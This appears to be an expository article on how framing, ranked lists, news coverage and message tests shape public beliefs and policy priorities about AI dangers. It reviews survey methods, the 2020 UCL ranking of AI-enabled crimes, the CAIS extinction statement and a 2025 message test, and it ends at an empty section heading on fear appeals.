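# How Lists, Videos and Examples of AI Danger Shape Public Beliefs and Policy Priorities

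## What framing is and how its effects are measured

In communication research, framing means choosing which aspects of a subject to emphasize in a message. Researchers have studied the framing of nuclear energy, climate change, nanotechnology and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Most people have little first-hand knowledge of how AI systems fail, so they get their ideas of the dangers from ranked lists, headlines, film images and online videos. These formats are short, so the people who make them have to leave out most of the evidence.

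A finding can lose its qualifications when it is retold, as happened with one from 2025. Sean Westwood, who directs the Polarization Research Lab at Dartmouth College, built an AI program that fills in online surveys and passes for a human respondent. According to the lab's summary, Westwood (2025), *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, called such technology a "severe, potentially existential threat" to survey research. 404 Media's headline, *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*, has no "potentially" and would work equally well as a video title. A hypothetical listicle (an article or video built as a numbered list) might present the same result as "No. 6: AI is faking public opinion".

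The summary keeps the word "potentially" and treats the matter as a problem of research methods. The headline drops "potentially" and presents the damage as current. The list item makes democracy the subject, and its number implies a comparison with other dangers that nobody has made. Westwood's demonstration did not measure how many such programs were answering real surveys, so a reader of any version would not know. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, later tested seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed their checks for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person.

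Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, quote two older definitions of a frame. William Gamson and Andre Modigliani (1987) called it "a central organizing idea or story line" that gives events their meaning and suggests what a controversy is about. Robert Entman (1993) emphasized selection: a communicator makes some aspects of reality more salient to promote a particular account of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. A frame is therefore the aspect of a subject that a message emphasizes, which suggests what the problem is. A framing effect is the difference in answers between people who saw one frame and people who saw another, or none. A poll that only finds the public worried does not measure a framing effect, because it does not compare these groups.

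### What the questions ask

The findings of a framing study depend heavily on whether it measures perceived likelihood, which is how probable people think an outcome is, or perceived severity, which is how bad they think it would be. A single question can easily mix up the two. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, first asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. They then realised that this question might blend likelihood with impact, so they asked about each separately in later experiments. Participants rated existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, as less likely than present harms such as bias and job loss, but about equally severe.

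Worry is a third outcome, and it is easy to express. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) reports how concerned Americans were about eight possible results of AI, each rated on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.45. Almost 40% were "extremely concerned" that fake photographs and audio could manipulate an election. A little under 30% were very or extremely concerned about robots caring for the elderly, which was near the bottom of the list. Because each result had its own rating, respondents could say they were extremely concerned about all eight.

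Priority is how high people place an issue when they must weigh it against others, which is different from how much it worries them. A survey question can use the word "priority" without asking people to make that comparison. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used a well-known 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a national poll that year, 70% of American voters agreed with it. They did not have to choose between AI and other issues, so the figure does not show whether they would put AI ahead of health care or housing.

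Support for a named policy also needs its own measure. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has separate questions on whether AI is an opportunity or a risk and whether it "requires regulation", since a person can see the risk and still distrust the regulator. The second question is still general, while *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) covers support for slowing AI development and for banning certain advanced systems, which some supporters of "regulation" may well reject.

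That study also treats trust in government and in AI companies as separate from perceived risk. Trust in the messenger should be measured whenever the messenger is an AI company. A company's warning might raise worry about AI while lowering trust in the company, or it might make the company look responsible. A survey that measures only worry would miss either effect on how people see the company.

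### How researchers study a message

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign each respondent a message. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so researchers can attribute differences in their answers to the message. The choice of comparison message matters a good deal. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a test of an AI tool that helps people write a personal story about the effects of a policy, in this case cuts to science funding. One group of 333 people used the tool to write about delayed medical care. Another 331 read a ready-made story about a girl whose cancer a new therapy had cured, and 343 used the tool to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The irrelevant task helps separate the effect of the story's content from the effect of writing with an AI. The ready-made story guards against demand effects, in which respondents change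 their answers because they guess what the researcher hopes to find. Its readers could guess this as easily as the people who wrote about delayed care.

The design cannot reproduce the setting in which people normally see such material. Participants read what the researchers gave them, but they might have scrolled past it on a phone.

A before-and-after study asks people the same questions before and after they receive a message, often with no comparison group. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a March 2026 Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their mean estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this was a move of only one band on a scale of seven broad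 bands. Fifty-four of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

The shift could have come from the arguments, the discussion afterwards, or a wish to agree with a speaker in the room, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell which. Kestin and Soares themselves point to social pressure and to an audience that chose to attend. For comparison, AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Soares also both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Newcomers to the topic shifted most, which fits real learning and deference to an authority about equally well.

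Researchers can also ask participants the same question before and after the treatment in a randomised experiment. Some have worried that the early question reveals the study's purpose or makes people stick to their first answer. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six experiments with and without the early question on 13,163 Americans. They recommend asking twice in most cases because it made the estimates much more precise and shrank the effects only slightly.

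In a forced-choice message test, also called MaxDiff, people see a few messages at a time and repeatedly pick the most and least compelling, until the analyst can order the whole set. *Discrete choice experiments*, a primer for communication researchers, notes that this is less demanding than ranking every item. Unlike a worry scale, the test makes people choose between messages, but it yields only a relative order. *Omnivores, Flexitarians, Vegetarians, and Vegans Attach Different Importance to Eleven Motives*, a study of food choices among 5,111 British adults, cautions that a low-ranked motive may still be important, only less so than the others. Likewise, a ranking of dangers has a top and a bottom whether the dangers are all grave or all trivial.

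People can also find a message compelling without changing their minds. Those who rate messages as persuasive do tend to shift their views more, but this may only be because agreeable people rate every message highly and shift a little in response to each. If so, ratings would not help a campaigner choose between messages. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* describes this dispute and cites newer randomised work in favour of ratings, in which anti-vaping advertisements that people found more persuasive left them less susceptible to vaping much later. Whether this holds for messages about AI is unknown. Choosing well may make only a modest difference in any case, since *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* reports small and highly variable differences between versions of a message.

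Focus groups, which are guided conversations among a handful of people, are good for learning what words people use, what they misunderstand and which objections they raise unprompted. They cannot show what share of the public holds a view, and one confident speaker can sway the rest of the group.

In a content analysis, researchers study the messages rather than the audience. They write a codebook, use it to sort each article or video, and check how often two people working separately assign the same code. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, applied this procedure to written survey answers and got an agreement score of 0.65, where 1 is perfect, before resolving disagreements. Researchers can use this method to measure how often newspapers mention extinction, but not what readers came to believe.

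### Demand effects, panels and repeated testing

A long-standing objection to survey experiments is that respondents may give the answers they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) tested this by repeating five political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and telling a random share of them what the researchers expected to find. One was a framing study, in which a news article presented a white supremacist rally as a matter of free speech. The frame did not have a larger effect among respondents who knew the hypothesis, as it should have if they wanted to help the researchers. A bonus of 25 cents for answering as the researchers hoped made a difference in some of the experiments, but not on average.

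Many respondents could not pick out the hypothesis from a list minutes after reading it. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, raises the possibility that demand effects are absent only because participants aren't paying attention. If so, inattention would also shrink framing effects, and an online study could understate the effect on someone who reads an article out of interest. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews the more recent evidence and concludes that the likely impact of demand effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. This conclusion applies better to an anonymous online survey than to a lecture hall, because online respondents get no cues from a researcher's face or voice.

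Most of these respondents come from online panels. Opt-in panels such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk pay people who sign up on their own. A probability panel such as AmeriSpeak recruits by random sampling, so its percentages represent the whole population better. An experiment on an opt-in panel can still show that one frame changed its participants' views more than another, but the general public's views might change more or less.

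Survey answers may also come from AI rather than a person. In surveys of 250 people in mid-2025, Xu and Malkin found signs of AI-assisted answers in under 10% of cases on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Their count includes people who used AI only to polish their wording, which the checks by Zhang and colleagues may not catch. Zhang and colleagues also showed that AI-assisted answers can change a result. Mechanical Turk respondents rated the use of AI in surveys as far more acceptable than people interviewed in person did (2.33 against 0.86), but the gap was no longer statistically significant after the suspect answers were removed. Recent findings from Mechanical Turk therefore deserve more suspicion than those from Prolific, where Hoes and Gilardi recruited in 2024.

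Preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data, makes it harder to present a lucky result as the one they were looking for, but lucky results can still occur. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. At the usual threshold, a test has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect, so if none of the 69 effects existed, testing them all would still produce three or four false positives on average.

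The remedy is to correct the p value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the message had no effect. Xu and Malkin used the Šidák correction, which changes a value *p* from one of *m* tests to 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. With ten tests, 0.01 becomes about 0.10. Hoes and Gilardi report both raw and corrected values, and one of their results rises from 0.04, below the significance threshold, to 0.25, well above it.

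### Effect size and duration

A p value is no guide to how large an effect is. For that, researchers use the effect size *d*: the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of individual answers. Suppose, to invent a case, that people who saw a warning about AI put their concern at 6.4 out of 10 on average, that people who did not see it put theirs at 6.0, and that the standard deviation is 2. Then

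*d* = (6.4 − 6.0) / 2 = 0.2

If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the message has a Φ(*d*/√2) chance of being more worried than a random person who did not, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here that chance is about 56%, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When Bingaman and colleagues compared a hopeful sentence about AI with an alarming one, they found a *d* of 0.17, which corresponds to a chance of about 55%. Detecting effects of this size requires large samples. To detect a *d* of 0.2 reliably, Jordan and colleagues cite around 1,000 respondents if researchers survey people only after the message, and 200 to 600 if they also survey them before it.

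*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing in general and found medium effects on attitudes and emotions, negligible effects on behaviour, and small effects when people saw competing frames. Competing frames are normal for AI, since warnings and promises often appear in the same news feed. A small shift across a whole electorate could still matter if it lasts.

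Evidence on how long framing effects last is thin, because most studies measure answers minutes after a single exposure. *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016) reviews experiments that questioned their participants again later. Most found effects that outlived the first exposure, but how long they lasted depended heavily on whether people also saw competing frames, and researchers knew little about how long emotional or behavioural effects last. Lecheler and Keer describe a further criticism, that news frames work by accumulation, which a one-shot experiment cannot capture. Such an experiment could therefore overstate the effect of one video, which may fade within days, or badly understate the effect of watching similar videos for a year. To show that a video had changed beliefs lastingly, researchers would have to question the same people again weeks later, after they had gone back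 to their usual news, and compare them with people who never saw the video.

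## How news coverage and ranked lists order AI dangers

News outlets rank the dangers of AI without meaning to. If a newspaper runs forty stories about AI and jobs for every one about AI and extinction, its readers may conclude that jobs are the bigger problem. People tend to treat the issues they hear about most as the most important, an effect communication researchers call agenda setting. A listicle numbers the dangers, but readers of either format seldom learn what determined the order.

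### Which dangers the news covers

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied English-language articles that outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They searched GDELT, a global news database, for 40 terms related to AI. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarise each harm. This gave them 12,385 articles and 36,793 harms.

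The model sorted each harm into one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risk. To check the model's labels, the researchers sorted 300 harms by hand. The model scored 0.90 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and wrong labels.

An article can describe several harms, so the shares below add up to more than 100%. The overall shares combine the researchers' counts for the six countries.

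| Category of harm | All articles | Highest country | Lowest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36% | South Africa, 45% | Israel, 25% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 33% | Australia, 39% | United States, 31% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20% | Israel, 26% | India, 16% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 19% | Israel, 21% | Australia, 14% |
| Misinformation | 19% | Australia, 22% | Israel, 15% |
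| Privacy and security | 15% | Israel, 19% | United States, 14% |
| Human-computer interaction, such as over-reliance | 9% | United Kingdom, 11% | Israel, 6% |

The category that includes job loss and inequality came first overall, mainly because American outlets supplied 64% of the articles. In Australia, India, Israel and the United Kingdom, misuse came first. The differences between countries were statistically significant in every category except privacy.

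For some countries, most of the articles came from one newspaper. The Daily Maverick supplied 148 of the 206 South African articles, and the Jerusalem Post 190 of the 266 Israeli ones. Allaham and colleagues suggest that South Africa's emphasis on socioeconomic harm may reflect the importance of social justice in African countries, but it could just as well reflect the interests of the Daily Maverick's newsroom.

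Coverage also differed by the political leaning of American outlets, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-biased outlets mentioned misuse in 43% of their articles and discrimination in 36%, more than any other group. They mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harm in only 26%, compared with 35% to 40% for the other groups.

Articles in the same category could make opposite complaints, depending on the outlet's political bias. In the discrimination category, right-biased outlets wrote that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT might be skewed against conservatives. Left-biased outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about police who arrested a pregnant woman after a facial recognition tool wrongly flagged her as a carjacking suspect. On AI safety, left-biased outlets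 wrote about chatbots with weak guardrails, while right-biased outlets wrote about the end of humanity. Only about 460 articles came from right-biased outlets, and over half of those were from two sites, HotAir and NewsBusters. NewsBusters exists to criticise liberal bias in the media, which may explain its interest in biased chatbots.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study by the same three researchers, covers 27 countries. It uses the same database and dates as the first study, so its 16,312 articles are not an independent check on the first result. It sorts risks into different categories. Societal risks, mostly economic harm and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of articles, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Cognitive risks such as over-reliance appeared in 14.2%, unsafe content in 8.3%, existential risk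 in 7.2% and environmental risk in 1.9%.

Existential risk appeared somewhat more often in right-biased outlets than in left-biased ones (9.1% against 6.8%). Among regions, it appeared most often in Europe and the Middle East (9.0% in both). Right-biased outlets in Oceania had the highest share of any group, 23.1%, but the sample contains very few of their articles. That figure and the 61.5% for societal risks in the same outlets are consistent with 3 and 8 articles out of 13.

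The coding was also weaker this time, with an F1 of 0.60. Allaham and colleagues kept only the six of their twelve categories in which the model found at least 70% of the harms that human coders had found. In some of the six, more than a third of the model's labels differed from the human ones, although in many of these cases both labels were plausible. The 7.2% for existential risk is therefore a rough figure.

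The order depends heavily on how the two studies group the dangers. The six-country study puts environmental harm in a category with jobs and inequality, which ranks first, while the 27-country study gives environmental harm its own category, which ranks last. The six-country study also groups extinction with unreliable chatbots under AI system safety.

Both studies give a passing mention the same weight as a front-page headline, and both miss most paywalled articles. In the six-country study, the researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified. Even so, a share of around 7% is hard to reconcile with the complaint that doomsday dominates AI news, at least up to October 2024. That figure doesn't show whether the extinction stories that do appear distract readers from present harms, which Hoes and Gilardi tested with headlines in Zurich.

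### The 2020 ranking of AI crimes

In February 2019 a team at University College London (UCL) brought 31 people together for two days to rank the crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. Fourteen came from universities, ten from police, defence and other public bodies, and seven from companies. The organisers had collected candidate crimes from academic papers, news reports and fiction, and the participants could add their own. Accidents and job losses could not make the list, however much harm they might do, because the exercise covered only crimes.

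Six groups judged each crime on four criteria: the harm to victims and society, the profit to the criminal, how easy the crime would be, and how hard it would be to stop. For each criterion, a group arranged cards on a grid with four spaces in the middle column and a single space at either end. Much like a forced-choice test, the grid required each group to pick one crime as the worst.

The organisers scored the columns from −3 to 3, averaged the groups' scores and put the four criteria on a common scale. They then calculated:

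severity = the smaller of (ease + difficulty of stopping) and (harm + profit)

A crime therefore needed to score well on both sums to rank high. Suppose one crime scores 2 on the first sum and −1 on the second, while another scores 0.4 on both. The formula gives them −1 and 0.4, so the second crime ranks higher. Adding all four criteria would give them 1 and 0.8, putting the first crime higher. The team acknowledged that it was unclear how to weight the criteria.

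Crimes that are more profitable for the criminal rank higher on the list even when they do no more harm, which readers of a list of "most dangerous" crimes are unlikely to guess. Scale also mattered a great deal. AI-assisted stalking ranked near the bottom because it targets one person at a time, though the organisers accepted that it does extreme damage to its victims. A panel from victims' charities might well have ranked it higher.

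Faked audio and video ranked highest. The high group also included five other crimes: driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. The team sorted the crimes into eight levels instead of giving each an exact rank, to avoid suggesting more precision than it had, and described the results as speculative.

University College London published its press release, *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), that August. It included the 15-year horizon, the mixed panel and all four criteria, but left out the grid, the formula and the doubts about weighting. It described the participants as "31 people with an expertise in AI", although the organisers had also invited people for their knowledge of crime and security. The release counted 20 crimes, while the team's paper gives 18 in its summary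 and describes 20 in its text.

News outlets then shortened it further. The Free Press Journal's wire story, *'Deepfakes' ranked as the most serious AI crime threat* (2020), had almost the same headline but omitted one criterion, how easy the crime would be to commit. The Independent's headline, *Deepfakes are the most dangerous crime of the future, researchers say*, didn't mention AI, so deepfakes appeared to rank above crimes such as murder. The article's first line limited the claim to AI crimes, but readers weren't told who ranked them or how.

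The headline of ZDNet's *Evil AI* referred to the "20 most dangerous crimes that artificial intelligence will create", but UCL had written only that AI "could be used to facilitate" them. The article did explain the panel and all four criteria, so its readers could judge the ranking better than The Independent's readers could. ZDNet's "complete ranking" lists only 19 of the 20 crimes, omitting the exploitation of biases in algorithms, such as manipulating search results.

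The ranking was already becoming dated when it was published. Clark (2020), in *Import AI 210*, a newsletter on AI research, noted that the panel had rated some crimes as fairly hard because they needed good text generation, and wondered how far newer language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 had changed that. The public first heard of GPT-2 during the workshop. Putting deepfakes first has held up reasonably well, since the UK AI Security Institute reports that criminals already use AI for impersonation scams. But it reports that they also use AI for cybercrime and social engineering, so this is weak evidence that deepfakes belonged above phishing.

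Readers might also worry more about whichever AI danger they meet first. This is an inference from written surveys, where people often favour options near the top of a list and pollsters shuffle the options for this reason. The UCL coverage cannot show whether readers do the same, because everyone saw deepfakes at number one. An experiment would have to give different people the same dangers in different orders. It would also have to vary the rank numbers separately from the order, because many videos count down and show number one last. Any effect of using a round number such as ten or twenty would need a separate test, but a top ten always leaves out the danger in eleventh place, even if it scored almost the same as the tenth.

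### How the measure changes the order

The choice of measure can reverse the order of a list of dangers even when everyone agrees on the facts. One measure is the expected number of deaths, which is the chance of the event multiplied by the number of people it would kill.

| Danger | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1,000 | 900 |
| B | 10% | 100,000 | 10,000 |
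| C | 1% | 100 million | 1,000,000 |

Ranking the dangers by likelihood gives the order A, B, C, and ranking them by expected deaths reverses it. If the chance of C were one in a million, its expected deaths would fall to 100 and it would be last on both lists, though it would still kill 100 million people if it happened.

C ranks above B if C's chance is more than 1 in 10,000, and above A if C's chance is more than 9 in a million. Records of past events may help estimate the chance of A, which is common, but they can rarely distinguish a chance of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million, so C's rank depends on an estimate that is very hard to check.

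Ordinary people's estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction vary widely. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 American adults how likely this was by 2100. Weighted to match the population, the average answer was 26% and the median 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would put the chance at exactly zero. Because of these differences, two people who agree on how bad extinction would be could still rank it very differently. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance means some 80 million expected deaths, enough to put extinction at the top of most lists, but for someone who answers zero it belongs at the bottom.

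### A list in one sentence

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence list of dangers, the *Statement on AI Risk*. The Center wrote that making human extinction by AI less likely should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", naming two others, pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Kestin and Soares used the statement in their study.

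DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) described the sentence's preamble as more than twice as long as the sentence itself. In the preamble, the Center acknowledged "a broad spectrum" of AI risks and explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders, since many people shared these worries privately. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* also quotes a critic who dismissed it as "self-serving hype". Both readings can be true, because an executive can be sincerely worried and still benefit from making the product sound powerful.

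The word "alongside" in the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement groups AI with pandemics and nuclear war without ranking it. Headlines exaggerated the comparison, starting with the Center's own. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was headed "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* made a similar claim.

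The risks listed beside AI also suggest what kind of problem it is. *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, asked why climate change was not listed with nuclear war and pandemics. It considered climate change a better analogy because fossil fuels, like AI, are widely used and bring large benefits along with their harms. Nuclear war and pandemics can begin suddenly, whereas ITIF expects the risks of AI to build up over time. Readers may want gradual regulation if they compare AI to climate change, but a treaty or a ban if they compare it to nuclear weapons.

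In its June 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of American adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The pollsters randomized the direction of the answer scale, so answer order is unlikely to explain the result. On a separate question, 58% said they supported the statement and 22% opposed it.

Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain why they agreed or disagreed with the CAIS statement. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* covers the 342 who disagreed, who could give more than one reason. The most common reason, which 36% gave, was that other priorities mattered more, and many named climate change. 23.4% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought it was not a threat yet. Only 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

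These percentages are easy to misread. The 36% comes to about 123 people, or 11% of the whole sample, and Rethink Priorities did not weight the answers to represent the country. Its press summary, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*, wrongly describes the 23% who rejected extinction as a share "of respondents". They were 23% of the dissenters and about 7% of everyone asked. The summary also gives 7.9% as the share who thought AI was not yet a threat, but in the full report that is the share who gave this reason together with other priorities.

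The statement may have provoked some of the objections by naming two other risks that compete for people's attention. One dissenter wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Rethink Priorities points out that someone who rejects the comparison might still support action on AI. People's stated reasons may also be rationalisations. Rethink Priorities proposed a direct test, comparing messages that mention other priorities with messages that do not.

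In an earlier poll, in April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked a separate sample of 2,444 adults to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction. It estimated that 42% of Americans would choose nuclear war and 4% would choose AI, which ranked below climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic. When YouGov let people choose up to three causes that year, about 17% included AI. When YouGov had people rate each cause separately, 44% called extinction from AI somewhat or very likely. The samples and wording differed, so the format may not explain the whole gap, but the percentage for AI was lower the more the question limited people's choices. In a later forced-choice test of 18 messages about AI, messages about jobs and children likewise ranked above those about extinction.

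## A message test that put jobs and children above extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners for stricter AI rules should not mention extinction first. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, and the other two work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Their main evidence is a forced-choice test of 18 short messages, which 1,063 Americans took on 20 and 21 October 2025.

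### How choices become scores

The test used three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Trippenbach and colleagues kept the messages similar in length but varied the tactic, such as stating a risk, telling a story or appealing to what most people think. Respondents came from five online panels, and the researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

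Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the best and the worst. A person saw each message about three times (15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3). Picking the best and worst of four messages ranks every pair except the middle two. That gives five of the six possible comparisons per question, or 75 per person over 15 questions.

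The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its "worst" votes from its "best" votes and divide by the number of times it appeared. Suppose, to invent a case, that ten people each see the same four messages once:

| Message | Best | Worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | (5 − 1) / 10 = 0.4 |
| Children | 4 | 1 | (4 − 1) / 10 = 0.3 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | (1 − 3) / 10 = −0.2 |
| Extinction | 0 | 5 | (0 − 5) / 10 = −0.5 |

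The paper's scores can be read in a similar way. A score of zero means that people chose a message as best about as often as they chose it as worst.

The four scores in the example add up to zero, as they always will if every message appears equally often, because each question produces one "best" and one "worst". Some messages must therefore score below zero even if all of them are persuasive. A message's score also depends on which other messages are tested. If a dull message about office software replaced the one about jobs, it might take most of the "worst" votes, and the extinction message would score higher with the same wording.

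The paper describes the choice in two ways. In one passage, the aim is to find the messages that would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In another, respondents pick the most and least "compelling" message. The two can differ, because a person could easily find a message about extinction compelling and still not know what to do about it.

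### Results by theme and group

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores. People tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk scored lowest.

The three messages about children scored about equally well, with less variation than in any other theme. Scores for the mental health messages varied a lot. One, in which the speaker called AI "a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it lowered the theme's overall score. The other two averaged zero.

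Each theme's average comes from only three messages, so the ranking of themes depends on how well the researchers wrote each message. Three sentences also had to represent every way of describing extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the theme mattered more than the tactic, since messages about jobs and children did well whichever tactic they used. Within those two themes, messages that stated a risk did better than appeals to consensus or vivid stories. This makes it less likely that bad wording alone explains the result for extinction, but the researchers acknowledge that they tested only a few of the possible messages.

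Older people, especially those over 65 with adult children, responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs. Women favoured the messages about children more than men did, and those messages ranked second among people who weren't parents. Messages about inequality did best with people aged 25 to 34, and messages about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

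Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24. That fourth place is uncertain because the group is only a small part of the sample. The paper's summary overstates these results when it calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", and *From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' web page about the study, repeats the claim.

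The news may have affected the order. In August 2025 the media heavily covered the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot, and focus group participants repeatedly brought it up. Participants also cared a great deal about employment but rarely connected it to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs, the top-scoring theme, may therefore be a poor way to get people to sign a petition.

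### The five-country survey

The case for focusing on jobs and children began with an earlier survey, in June 2025, when Seismic questioned about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the press release for the survey, reports that 60% of respondents were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about AI causing mass unemployment. It also reports that 52% of parents would worry if their child became friends with an AI. The figure for a romantic relationship is 67% in the press release and 69% in the later paper.

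Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one of several pressures that make life less stable, rather than as a separate problem. This would explain why AI itself ranks low while its effects on work and family cause concern. Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* ("AI is expected to make almost everything worse", 2026) reports results from a Swedish version of the survey that fit this view. The 2,013 people questioned that March considered war and crime the biggest problems and expected AI to worsen both. They were most pessimistic about its effects on disinformation and unemployment.

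AI's low rank may already be out of date. In a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, reported in June 2026, just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, which placed it ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). The countries and the question differed from Seismic's, so the two polls cannot show how much opinion changed.

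Trippenbach and colleagues write that around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI in various polls, including Seismic's, about the same share as for relationships and jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports only that, according to Seismic, the public ranks existential risk lowest among its AI concerns. Both can be true because a ranking is only relative, so the low rank does not show that people are unconcerned.

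### Why extinction messages might do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. One, drawn from terror management theory, is that people avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to the theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message and hold more tightly to what they already believe. On this view, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attracts attention but then puts people off.

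Another possible explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI capability doubles every year. After ten years it is 1,024 times its starting level, but someone who expects it to grow each year by the same amount as in the first year would predict only 11 times. Forecasts in which AI rapidly improves itself would therefore seem unrealistic to that person.

The last is that extinction by AI has no connection to anything people have experienced, whereas most people can imagine losing a job or worrying about a child. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves (the self-reference effect).

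The message test recorded which messages people preferred, but not their thoughts about death, their grasp of exponential growth or how personally relevant they found each message. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they applied the theories to AI by inference, without direct experimental evidence.

Some of their results fit the explanations poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality, even though these weapons also bring death to mind and few Americans have experience of them. People over 65 responded strongly to messages about jobs, although many of them have retired, which suggests that people care about more than their own situation. *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M.'s study of 16 concerns about AI, found that 55% of participants were highly concerned about its effects on society, while only 2.4% worried more for themselves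 than for society. If people underestimate how fast AI will improve, they should also underestimate job losses.

A simpler explanation is that people think extinction is less likely than present harms, as Hoes and Gilardi found. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% has a good reason to choose a message about jobs, even without a psychological defence. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure how likely each respondent thinks extinction is, and vary whether a message mentions death or rapid growth while keeping the rest the same.

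Trippenbach and colleagues also use Google searches to argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but stayed very low compared with searches for "AI suicide" after Raine's death. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time as those for "AI suicide". But people often search for a name or an event in the news, and someone who already fears extinction has little reason to look it up. Trippenbach and colleagues call this evidence limited.

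### What research on fear appeals found

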